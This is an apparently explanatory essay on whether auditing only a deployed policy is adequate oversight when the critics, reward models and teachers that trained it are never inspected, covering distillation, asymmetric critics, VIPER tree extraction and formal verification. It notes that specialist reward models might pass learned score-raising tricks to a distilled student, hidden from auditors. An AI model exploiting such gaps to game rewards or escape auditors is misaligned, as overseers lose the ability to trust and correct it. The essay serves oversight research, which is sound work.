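# What a deployed policy inherits from critics, reward models and teachers that are not inspected

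## The models that shape a policy and disappear before deployment

In machine learning, a policy is a function that maps what a system observes to what it does. Examples include a language model that picks the next word of an answer and a controller that turns a walking robot's joint readings into motor commands. Developers usually train a policy with other models, which score its outputs, predict how well it will do, or supply behavior for it to copy. They then ship the policy without those models. An auditor who receives the shipped policy can run it, probe it and sometimes inspect its internals, but cannot examine the models that shaped it. Whether such an audit can be adequate oversight depends on what those models pass on to the policy and whether the auditor can detect it there.

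*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used many such models to train Nemotron 3.5 Super, a language model with 120 billion parameters. NVIDIA started from the weights of an earlier model and trained it on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to match the output probabilities of a larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. For a later training stage on Indian languages, Gemma 4 translated English documents, graded its own translations and rewrote the weak ones. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model grading itself may favor its own work. Kimi K3 wrote worked solutions in mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote proofs, and GLM-5.2 wrote solutions to programming contests. NVIDIA then trained specialist models for video reasoning, visual tool use and alignment, and merged their abilities into a single model.

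NVIDIA's list of released checkpoints has nine entries for Super and the smaller Lightning: base models, finished models, compressed versions, and small helper models that speed up text generation. The list does not include the specialists. NVIDIA did publish training datasets and recipes, so outsiders can examine part of what went into training.

Merging specialist models has become common. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve of them, each with 250 billion parameters, into one deployable model, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven. According to *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026), developers of several recent frontier models have adopted the method.

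### What each model receives and emits

The names for these models describe roles, and one network can hold several of them over its life.

| Role | Receives | Emits |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Observations and its own past actions | An action, or a probability for each possible action |
| Reward model | An output, usually with the prompt that led to it | A score that training pushes the policy to raise |
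| Critic | The situation at some point during a task | An estimate of the total reward still to come |
| Teacher | The student's input, sometimes with extra information | Target actions or target probabilities |
| Student | What the deployed system will receive | Actions or probabilities that training pulls toward the teacher's |

Reward models and critics are easy to confuse because both output a number. A reward model defines what counts as good. In the original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators ranked a model's answers and developers trained a reward model to imitate the rankings (Robert and Qader, 2026, *One Symptom, Three Levers*). A critic takes the reward as given and predicts how much of it the policy will collect from that point on.

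Privileged information is anything that a model used in training receives but the deployed policy never will, such as the reference solution to a problem. The "trainer" is everything that shaped the policy but is not deployed with it: critics, reward models, teachers and the data they produced. Policy-only inspection examines the deployed policy's code, weights or behavior, but no part of the trainer.

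### A robot with no sensor for friction

A physics simulator stores the friction of the floor as a number. A real robot has no instrument that reads it, and *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes accurate measurement of friction or payload weight as nearly impossible. Engineers call such a task partially observable. The state $s_t$ is the full condition of the robot and its surroundings at time $t$, friction included. The observation $o_t$ is what the sensors deliver. A wet floor and a dry one can produce the same observation while the robot stands still, and they come apart only once a foot pushes off and slips. So the policy has to work from the history, the sequence of observations and actions up to the present:

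$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, built a controller for a four-legged robot. They first trained a teacher in simulation, where it received the friction, the shape of the terrain around each foot, the contact forces and any outside push. Then they trained a student that received only readings from the robot's own body, including those from the past two seconds. The student walked in the simulator, and at each moment the teacher computed the action it would have taken in the same situation. Training reduced the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's, and between the teacher's internal summary of the terrain and the student's estimate of that summary. They trained on the student's own walks because a student drifts into situations that the teacher's trajectories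 never covered. *SleepWalking* (2026) also raises this risk for robots of this kind.

When Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of network by reinforcement learning alone, without the teacher, it could not walk on a slope or cross a step. Giving the controller two seconds of memory instead of 20 milliseconds also reduced how far it strayed under a sideways push of 50 newtons by 35.5%. The team put only the student on the physical robots, which crossed mud, snow and running water.

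Developers can also give the extra information to the critic but not to anything the policy copies, as Sony AI did for a table-tennis robot.

### Two update rules

Most of the influence that a trainer has on a policy passes through one of two formulas. The policy gradient belongs to reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, collects rewards and shifts toward the actions that paid off. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, write it as

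$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^\pi(h_t,a_t)\, \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy with those weights takes action $a_t$ after history $h_t$.
- $J(\pi_\theta)$ is the expected return, meaning the average total reward, with later rewards discounted.
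- $\nabla_\theta$ marks the direction in which to move the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest.
- $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, is the discount.
- $A^\pi(h_t,a_t)$ is the advantage: the return to expect after this action, minus the return to expect on average from the same history.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many runs of the current policy.

In words, the rule raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, and lowers it where the advantage is negative. Nobody knows the true advantage, so many algorithms put a critic $\hat V$ in its place:

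$$\hat A_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward just received. Suppose the discount is 0.9, the action earned a reward of 1, and the critic's estimate went from 10 before the action to 12 after it. The estimated advantage is 1 + 0.9 × 12 − 10 = 1.8, and the update makes the action more probable. Had the critic put the later value at 8, the estimate would have been −1.8. The same action with the same reward would then have become less probable. An error in the earlier value does less harm, because subtracting any function of the history leaves the average gradient unchanged. An error in the later value can tilt the update itself.

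*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO) and its variants as the most widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models. PPO limits how far one update can move the policy, and its standard form uses a critic. Other methods work without a critic by sampling several answers to one prompt and comparing each with the rest of the group. The developers of Motif 3 trained six of their seven specialists this way.

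Discarding a critic can leave behind weights that its objective helped to train. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a PPO setup in which the critic is a small output layer on top of the policy's network, and the training loss adds the policy and critic objectives. Removing the critic removes only that output layer, so the layers it shared with the policy are still deployed.

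Distillation, the training of a student to match a teacher, uses the other formula. For a language model, the loss at position $n$ of a text is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities lie:

$$D_n = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{W}} p_T(w \mid x, c, \hat y_{<n})\, \log \frac{p_T(w \mid x, c, \hat y_{<n})}{p_S(w \mid x, \hat y_{<n})}$$

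Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat y_{<n}$ is the text before position $n$, and $\mathcal{W}$ is the vocabulary, about 150,000 tokens in the models that Robert and Qader discuss. The teacher and student give token $w$ probabilities $p_T$ and $p_S$ of coming next. Any privileged information is written as $c$, which is empty in ordinary distillation. In on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student, $c$ may be the solution to the problem. The full loss averages $D_n$ over all positions and reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's everywhere.

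If a vocabulary has two words, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. Its derivative with respect to the student's raw score for a word is proportional to $p_S - p_T$, so the update raises the first word's score and lowers the second's by the same amount. A reward would give one number for the whole answer, whereas the distillation loss gives a correction for every word in the vocabulary at every position, so it can carry much more information from trainer to policy.

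Developers also use the formula with teacher and student exchanged. Robert and Qader explain that the version above pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might do, while the reversed version lets it settle on one of the teacher's behaviors. NVIDIA used the form above for Lightning and a variant of the reversed one for Super. Solar Open 2's developers used the reversed form and added no reward, because they considered each specialist's reward "already implicit in its distribution" and wanted to avoid giving the student a reward it could game.

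The twelve specialists include one for safety and one for human preference. If either had learned a trick to raise its score, the distillation loss would not filter it out, and an auditor who inspected only the student would find no reward to question in its final training objective.

### Three meanings of "transparent"

People call a policy transparent in at least three senses. In the strictest, the policy is a readable rule, which a person can follow from input to action or a program can check. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) turns trained networks into small decision trees and prints them as ordinary if-else code. It also warns that a tree with too many rules stops being interpretable, even though every step is still visible. The term "transparent policy" should apply only to readable policies.

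An auditor with access to a network's weights can see every number in it and measure its internal activity, but this is weaker than having a rule to read. Lee and colleagues examined their own student in a similar way. They froze it and trained a separate network to reconstruct the hidden terrain from the student's internal activity. The reconstruction picked up foot contacts and the rise of a step after a collision, so the student had evidently formed estimates of things it never received as input. But training the second network required the simulator's true values, so an auditor with only the weights would have had to build an equivalent simulator first.

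With observable behavior, the auditor can only supply inputs and record outputs.

The value of each kind of access depends on what the overseer wants to know. Testing shows fairly well what a policy will do under ordinary conditions, but it is harder to find out why the policy does it. The table-tennis robot in Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) tends to strike the ball earlier after the bounce than people do, even on shots where stepping back would work better. Anyone can see this on video. Peter Dürr, the project's lead engineer, reports that the habit "just emerged" from training and that the team does not much like it. He expects better exploration during training to bring more human-like timing, so the team is looking for a fix in the training process.

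Overseers worry most about what a policy will do on inputs nobody has tried, and here knowledge of its training can mislead them. Lee and colleagues trained their robot only on rigid simulated ground, so a cautious reader of the training record would have doubted that it could cross mud or snow, but field trials showed that it could. Knowing which inputs a policy lacks can also reveal how it will fail. The robot's controller takes no input from cameras or depth sensors, and the team states that the robot will walk off a cliff if someone commands it to. Kohler and colleagues point to a less visible danger, shortcut learning, in which a policy relies on a coincidence in its training environment and fails once the coincidence ends.

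### The question and two starting positions

Is policy-only inspection adequate oversight, when the policy took its shape from models that nobody inspected?

One argument for inspecting only the deployed policy is that it is the only part that acts after deployment. Two policies with identical weights respond identically to every input, whatever their histories, so any harm done by the models that trained a policy must be present in the policy itself. A standard for behavior can apply to the policy directly, and a flawed teacher is no reason to reject a student that meets the standard. Inspecting the training models would also take a lot of work. For Solar Open 2, it would mean examining twelve networks of 250 billion parameters each to learn about one, and the twelve are no easier to interpret.

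The opposing argument is that any harm must be in the deployed policy's function, but that testers are unlikely to find it there. Even the walking robot's student policy takes 6,000 numbers of sensor history as input at every step, and Nemotron 3.5 Super accepts prompts of up to a million tokens. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. An auditor who knows that a policy learned from a teacher with privileged information, or from a reward model with a known bias, has a reason to test some inputs before others.

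People who hold either position can accept the other's premise. They disagree about how much knowing the causes narrows the search, compared with spending the same effort on more tests of the policy itself. That difference shrinks as the policy gets smaller, because someone who patiently reads a decision tree with a few dozen nodes has little left to search for.

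## Checking a readable policy without knowing how it was trained

A person can read a small decision tree from top to bottom, but a program can sometimes do better and prove that the tree never does a particular thing. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, write a typical safety property as

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0 \;\; \forall t \le n: \; s_t \in S_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \text{where } s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t))$$

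This means that the system stays inside the safe set at every step up to the horizon $n$, from every start state in the set $S_0$. The function $f$ gives the next state after the policy $\pi$ acts.

The formula refers to a policy, an environment, some start states and a safe set, but not to a critic, a reward model or a teacher. A teacher with bad values could still have shaped the tree, but it could not have made the proved statement false. This is the best argument for policy-only inspection. People who use proof software rely on the same reasoning. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that nobody needs to trust a language model that writes proofs, because the proof checker rejects incorrect proofs.

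Decision trees suit this kind of proof because they cut the space of states into boxes and take a single action in each. König and colleagues' verifier starts with one box that holds all the start states. It cuts that box along the tree's thresholds, computes where each piece goes under its action, and repeats this for the next step. If no piece leaves the safe set, the property holds for all of the infinitely many start states. Because the verifier rounds the boxes outward, a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm.

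### How VIPER copies a network into a tree

Neural networks are easier to train than trees but much harder to verify. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore trained a network first and then copied it into a tree. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses two things from the network: the action it would take in each state, and its Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the network from then on. $V(s)$ is the total reward to expect from following the network from the start. VIPER works in rounds:

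1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round the current policy is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each visited state with the network's action there, and add the result to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state the weight $w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, and draw a new dataset in which states appear in proportion to their weights.
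4. Fit a decision tree to that dataset with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree one split at a time.

After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that did best in testing. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds and sampled ten games per round.

Steps 1 and 2 come from an older algorithm, DAGGER. They train the tree on its own runs for the same reason the walking robot trained on its own walks. VIPER adds the weight, which measures how much reward the worst available action would lose.

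Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why a tree that imitates a network should be scored by the reward it loses rather than by how often it disagrees with the network. A large reward lies down a side turning near the left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. The network walks left and takes the turning. A tree that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the turning, but it earns nothing. A tree that always goes right disagrees with the network almost everywhere and still earns nearly the full reward. Counting disagreements would therefore favor the always-left tree.

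It is less clear how much the weighting helps in practice. In Bastani and colleagues' version of Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAGGER needed 7,967. On the standard Atari version, Kohler and colleagues found that trees of equal size did about equally well with and without the weights. They suggest that the conflict could come from poorly estimated Q-values, a different kind of test at the nodes, or a different way of limiting tree size.

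### What the proofs covered

| Task | Tree | What Bastani and colleagues proved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong: one paddle, and a wall in place of the opponent | 31 nodes | The paddle never misses, after a repair | The ball starts in the upper half with a minimum vertical speed |
| Cart-pole: balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps | Linear approximation of the physics |
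| Cart-pole, copied from a different teacher | 3 nodes, with linear formulas at the leaves | The system returns to upright from any state within 0.03 of it | Polynomial approximation of the physics |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Small changes to the input do not change the action | Five randomly chosen states |

The toy Pong tree had played perfectly in tests before the verifier found a way for it to lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss. The original network did not fail from the same start, so the copying had introduced the fault, and checking the network there would not have revealed it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix the problem by either adding one node at the top of the tree or making the paddle one unit longer. The verifier then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired system never loses.

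For Atari Pong, measuring how far an input could move before the tree's action changed took under three seconds per state. On a neural network for the same game, a leading verifier of the time took between 12 and 649 seconds for each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

The ten-step proof for cart-pole is correct, but it is little evidence of safety beyond ten steps. König and colleagues used VIPER to extract 21 new cart-pole trees from another network. The three that scored close to the maximum passed a ten-step check. Over 200 steps, the verifier could not prove any of the 21 safe, and simulations found failures in 20. One of the three high scorers failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled start states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 random starts would have about a 0.012% chance of finding a failure, and an auditor would need roughly 25 million starts for a 95%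 chance.

The same verifier also worked without changes on trees that König and colleagues had trained directly by reinforcement learning, with a critic and no neural teacher, because it doesn't depend on where a tree came from. The team then used the failures the verifier found as starting points for more training, with a fresh critic each time. In a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, none of the 12 original trees passed. After the extra training, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. On cart-pole, the verifier ran out of memory before it could prove any tree safe for all 200 steps.

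### Where the network still shapes the tree

VIPER discards the network, but only after using its Q-values to determine which states the tree must get right. Suppose the size limit allows the tree only one leaf, so it must take the same action in states A and B, which it visits equally often.

| State | Q for left | Q for right | Network's action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | right | 1 |
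| B, with correct values | 10 | 0 | left | 10 |
| B, with one value misjudged | 10 | 9.5 | left | 0.5 |

If the network's values are correct, B supplies ten elevenths of the resampled data, so the tree goes left everywhere, losing one point in A and nothing in B. Suppose instead that the network estimates the value of going right in B as 9.5 when it is really 0. The weight of B then falls to 0.5, A supplies two thirds of the data, and the tree goes right everywhere. It is now correct in A but loses ten points in B.

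The network still goes left in B, since 10 is more than 9.5. Testing its behavior would not reveal the mistake, because it concerns an action that the network never takes. Such a mistake is also likely in the lowest Q-value, because a well-trained network rarely takes its worst action and so collects little data about the consequences. A tree with two leaves could copy both actions, and the misjudged value would do no harm. The weights therefore matter most for small trees, which are also the ones people can read.

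A verifier checking that the policy never goes right in B would reject the faulty tree without needing the Q-values. But an overseer who had not thought of B would have no reason to run that check, and reading the Q-values might not help, since they wrongly mark B as unimportant. To find the error in the trainer, the overseer would have to try the bad action in B and compare the outcome with the network's estimate.

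For some of the trees in the table of proofs, the weights came from the network's action probabilities rather than from estimates of reward. Bastani and colleagues trained the toy Pong network, and the one behind the ten-step cart-pole proof, with policy gradients, which do not produce Q-values, so they used the logarithm of each action's probability instead. A state then gets a high weight when the network strongly prefers its chosen action to its least likely one, whether or not that confidence is justified.

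In teams of agents, the weights can also depend on information that the trees never receive. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to such teams and limited each tree to a depth of six. Each tree receives only its own agent's observations, but the critic that supplies the weights receives those of all the agents.

Copying the network can also waste a small tree's capacity. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found that size-limited VIPER trees use splits to copy the network in states the tree never reaches. When they optimized trees directly for reward, seven decision nodes came close to the best possible policy in 8 of 13 tasks. Their method needs a complete model of the task, whereas the method in *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) needs only a simulator and searches through possible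 trees without a teacher. It is guaranteed to find the best tree only for the chosen start states, a fixed list of candidate tests, and environments with no randomness. The search also grows quickly. With 100 candidate tests and two actions, there are about 640 billion ways to fill in a tree with five tests, although the algorithm can rule out many of these without trying them.

### A proof needs a property and a model of the world

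Someone has to decide what to prove about a policy, and a high reward is a poor guide. Bastani and colleagues' first cart-pole policies earned perfect rewards because the pole never fell below the permitted height. But when the team checked for stability, the system did not settle at the upright position under either the tree or the network that taught it. They had to start again with a different teacher to get a stable tree.

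The reward in the Atari game Seaquest has a similar problem. According to the manual, the player should rescue divers, but the score doesn't reward the policy for bringing them to the surface. Kohler and colleagues used their method, INTERPRETER, to copy a trained network into a program of 32 nodes, which rarely rescued anyone. A proof that this program earned the highest possible score would have certified the wrong behavior. When the team added one line that sends the player up once it has collected a diver, the share of cases with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

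Reading a policy can reveal a fault that nobody has specified as a property to check. One of the six tests in INTERPRETER's Pong program used the opponent's vertical position where it should have used the ball's. The two are 99.9% correlated in the normal game, so ordinary play would hardly reveal the difference. When Kohler and colleagues substituted the ball's position, the program played as well as before and also coped with a modified game in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The repair required no retraining, which counts in favor of inspecting the policy. However, earlier research had already reported that Pong policies learn this shortcut, so the team knew what to look for.

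The proof also needs a model of the environment, because changing the environment can change the result. In toy Pong, the same tree that could lose with the original paddle provably cannot lose with a longer one. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that their tree for that game never loses. They proved only the narrower result about small changes to the input.

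*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks on single decisions from checks on whole sequences. A single-decision check tests whether the policy ever picks a forbidden action for a given set of inputs, and it needs no model of what happens next. A policy can pass such checks and still fail later as small errors build up. Sequence checks can catch this, but most methods assume that the environment's behavior is known or well approximated. Sequence checks are even harder for policies with memory, such as the walking robot's, because the verifier must consider every history that could really occur. The survey describes separating these from impossible histories as an open problem.

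It also matters whether the deployed policy is the one that was checked. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied neural policies for teams of simulated drones into decision trees. Using a verifier, they calculated a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees, below the limit of 1%, and found that 16 of 18 properties held. But the trees match the networks on only 97.9% of decisions, so these results may not apply to the networks. Farooq and Iqbal simulated the networks separately and got figures within 0.6 percentage points of those for the trees. If the networks fly the drones, the relevant evidence is that simulation, which tests only a sample of cases. The results for the trees also depend on a statistical model of how neighboring drones behave, which the team estimated from 1,000 runs.

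Copying can fail in other ways when the teacher has information that the student lacks. VIPER's tasks avoid this difficulty because the tree has essentially the same information as the network it copies.

### Trees too large to read

A verifier can work with a decision tree too large for any person to follow. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about 1,800 to 4,200 decision nodes per drone. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 9,757 nodes for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, and did not report any proof about it.

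INTERPRETER keeps its trees small partly by letting a node compare two quantities, such as the positions of the player and the ball. Programs of 16 nodes were enough to match or beat the networks on classic control tasks such as cart-pole, and programs of 64 nodes did so on six of eight Atari games. They failed to control two simulated walking and hopping robots. The results conflict for half-cheetah, another simulated robot. Kohler and colleagues report that their trees matched the network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) used the same method with up to 1,024 leaves and reports a reward of 5,023, compared with 8,898 for the network.

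Ringer and Tokic start with a large tree and shrink it by editing and retesting. Their most successful procedure runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node, and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then merges neighboring leaves that have the same action, runs the smaller tree, and measures the reward. If the reward has fallen too far, the procedure rejects the edit and tries again with half the batch. A record lists each accepted edit and its measured effect.

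The developer limits how much reward can be lost in a single edit and in total. Suppose the original tree earns a reward of 200, and the limits are 5% per edit and 20% overall. The first edit must leave a reward of at least 190. If it leaves 192, the next must leave at least 182, and no edit may take the reward below 160.

On cart-pole, the procedure cut a tree from eight leaves to six without loss. On a spacecraft-landing task, the reward fell from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to 137.9 with 116, then rose to 206.4 with 32. Rewards varied so much between landings that small differences between these trees mean little. Ringer and Tokic also warn that the number of leaves is only a rough measure of readability, because a larger tree whose tests use familiar quantities may be easier to understand than a smaller one.

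The weak point of this procedure for safety is its test, which checks the pruned tree by average reward. The procedure removes the branches that the policy uses least, and one of those may prevent a rare accident. König and colleagues' cart-pole trees show how little one can learn about rare accidents from an average. A proof about the original tree also does not carry over to the pruned one, so a developer who wants both a short tree and a guarantee has to run the verifier again after pruning, as Bastani and colleagues did after their repairs.

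### Why exhaustive checking does not reach language models

A proof about a large language model, like a proof about a tree, would hold however the model was trained, but it is hard to get. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of possible inputs is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the input's length. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about $6 \times 10^{51}$ inputs of only ten tokens. A verifier that can only run the model may have to try all of them, because the only input that produces a bad output could be the last one it tries.

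A verifier with access to the weights can treat many inputs at once, as it can with a tree's boxes. But this is harder for a network, which mixes its inputs through many layers, than for a tree, which has a limited number of boxes with one action in each. Even for the simple networks that current verifiers handle best, the worst-case effort grows exponentially with the network's size. Marzari and colleagues add that transformers, the networks behind most language models, work from histories of varying length and contain operations that break the assumptions of many existing verifiers. They list verifying such policies as an open direction. Agarwal and colleagues' method translates a transformer into a simpler machine that existing tools can analyze, but the translation is approximate and covers a transformer with only one layer.

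Even faster verifiers would need a property to check and a model of the world. "The pole stays within 12 degrees of upright" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has an agreed formula for "the answer does not mislead the reader", or equations for what a reader will do with the answer.

Inspecting a language model therefore means sampling its behavior or reading parts of its weights. If 1,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for prompts drawn in the same way. Studying the weights can show that a model represents certain information, as it did for the walking robot's estimate of the terrain, but not what the model will do with that information on every input. Experiments are needed to measure how often such audits find a real flaw.

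## Critics that see more than the policy

The Q-values that VIPER takes from a network can mislead a small tree even when the tree and the network have the same information. Developers often give the critic privileged information that the policy does not receive, as Sony AI did for its table-tennis robot. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues brought this method to robotics in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017). The "actor" is the policy, and "asymmetric" refers to the different inputs of the two networks.

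Pinto and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to pick up a block, push it forward or move it to a target. The policy received camera images with depth, while the critic received the simulator's state, including the positions and velocities of the joints and the block. The critic could therefore estimate future reward without first learning to find the block in a picture. The team then ran the policy on a real arm, without the critic and without any training on real images, and the policy succeeded in all 15 trials, five for each task. A policy whose critic also received only images failed all 15, and the best policy trained to imitate an expert with access to the state succeeded in three. Fifteen trials is a small sample, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

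### A score instead of an answer

The policy gradient uses the critic to estimate each action's advantage. If the critic also receives privileged information $i_t$, the one-step estimate becomes

$$\hat A_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(h_{t+1}, i_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t, i_t)$$

Pinto and colleagues used a different rule, for policies that output one definite action instead of probabilities. Their critic rates pairs of states and actions, and the update moves the policy's action in the direction that raises the rating:

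$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_a \hat Q(s_t,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(o_t)}\; \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o_t)\Big]$$

If the rating rises as the gripper moves left, the update changes the weights so that the gripper moves slightly further left. Under both rules, the critic rates the policy's actions and never outputs an action for the policy to copy.

In a small example, a reward of 1 lies behind one of two doors, each equally likely. The other door gives 0, and opening either door ends the task. Before choosing, the policy can listen, which reveals the correct door but gives a reward of −0.1.

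If a policy never listens and opens each door half the time, a critic that is given the reward's location still predicts 0.5, because the policy is guessing. When the policy opens the left door, the advantage is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 if the reward is there and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 if it is on the right. The policy has the same history in both cases, so the two updates change the same probability by equal and opposite amounts. They cancel on average, and the critic's information about the reward's location does not reach the policy.

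### Why an exact critic leaves the objective alone

Baisero and Amato (2022) proved in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that this cancellation holds in general when the critic receives both the history and the state. Ebi and colleagues extended the proof to any privileged signal that depends on the state, such as a single sensor reading or a partial description. The proof compares $Q^\pi(h_t,a_t)$, the expected return after action $a_t$ given only the history, with $Q^\pi(h_t,i_t,a_t)$, the expected return when the signal $i_t$ is also known.

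1. The policy chooses its action from the history alone. Once the history is fixed, the action therefore carries no further information about the signal.
2. Averaging the informed value over all the signals that could accompany the history gives back the ordinary value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i_t \mid h_t}\big[Q^\pi(h_t,i_t,a_t)\big] = Q^\pi(h_t,a_t)$$

3. The other factor in the policy gradient, $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, does not contain the signal. It stays constant during the averaging, so the informed value can replace the ordinary one without changing the average of the product.
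4. Adding up all the time steps gives the same gradient as before:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, g_t\, Q^\pi(h_t,i_t,a_t)\Big]$$

In the door example, the informed value of opening the left door is either 1 or 0, and it averages 0.5, the same as the ordinary value.

With an exact critic of this kind, training has the same objective and settles on the same policies as it would without the signal. The signal mainly changes how noisy the updates are. Ebi and colleagues point out that the signal could even be the action of an expert who sees the full state. The critic would use that action to predict reward, but the update would contain no term that trains the policy to imitate the expert.

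Less noise can make learning much faster. Suppose a walking robot will collect about 10 points on a dry floor and 4 on a wet one, both floors are equally likely, and its next step doesn't affect the total. A critic that doesn't receive the floor's friction as input predicts 7. The same step then scores +3 on the dry floor and −3 on the wet floor, and training has to average out these errors over many runs. A critic that receives the friction predicts 10 or 4, so the step scores 0 on both floors.

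Language models can benefit in the same way. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles and programming tasks. In Sudoku, the critic received the solved grid, while the policy received only the puzzle and its own work so far. In a task about predicting what programs do, the critic received three other attempts at the same problem and their scores. The critic with extra information led to the highest training reward in all four experiments, each with two or three runs per method. The gain was largest in Sudoku, perhaps because an ordinary critic has to work out much of the solution before it can tell whether a partly filled grid is correct so far.

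Venkatraman and colleagues also give a condition for safe signals. Given the text so far, the signal must be independent of the next token. A fixed reference solution satisfies this condition. The rest of the model's own answer and the score it later receives do not, because both depend on the token the critic is helping to judge.

Two critics can leave the objective unchanged and still produce different policies when training stops at the same point, because the policy may learn at a different speed with each. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes giving a critic the reference answers to mathematics problems. Training reward and accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems used as a test, both rose faster than with a critic that did not see the answers. But test accuracy also peaked earlier, which suggests that the policy began to overfit its small training set sooner.

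Giving a critic more information does not always help. Ebi and colleagues compared critics on twelve tasks, with 20 runs of each. Critics given selected signals often matched or beat critics given the full state, and in one memory task a critic with no privileged signal did best. The researchers suggest that parts of the state unrelated to the reward make the critic's job harder.

### A critic that sees the state but not the history

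The theorem requires a critic that receives the history along with the privileged signal, but Pinto and colleagues' critic received only the state. Baisero and Amato explain that this did no harm there because each camera image showed almost the whole workspace, so the image and the state contained nearly the same information. A state-only critic becomes a problem when the policy has to gather information.

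In the two-door example without discounting, the policy so far rarely listens. It opens the correct door when it has information about where the reward is, and guesses otherwise. Listening gives the policy information but does not move the reward, so the state does not change.

| What the critic receives | Value before listening | Value after listening | Rating of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| State only | about 0.5 | about 0.5, because the state is the same | −0.1 |
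| History and state | about 0.5 | 1 | −0.1 + 1 − 0.5 = +0.4 |

The state-only critic's rating of listening includes the reward lost by listening but none of the benefit, while its rating of guessing is close to zero. Training therefore makes listening even rarer, and the policy ends up guessing. It earns 0.5 on average, when it could have earned 0.9.

Two training runs with the same reward and the same kind of critic can produce opposite behaviors, depending on how often the policy listens at the start. If the policy listens with probability $p$, its average return is $0.5 + 0.4p$, and a state-only critic trained with the one-step rule converges to that value. A guess earns 0.5, so its average rating is $-0.4p$, while listening is always rated −0.1. If $p$ starts below 0.25, listening has the worse rating and training eliminates it, whereas if $p$ starts above 0.25, guessing has the worse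 rating and is eliminated instead.

Baisero and Amato call this problem history aliasing, because the critic cannot distinguish histories that lead to the same state. One of the two general results they proved about it is that the value of a state is usually not well defined in partially observable tasks. In the example, the left-hand state is worth 1 to a policy that has listened and about 0.5 to one that has not, and the state does not determine which value applies. A learned critic will still output a number, but its training target shifts with the mix of histories in recent data.

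Their other result is that a state-only critic's value can be well defined but still biased. Two histories can leave the same uncertainty about the state but lead the policy to behave differently. Their true values then differ, because the policy will earn different rewards. A state-only critic must give both histories the same value on average, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

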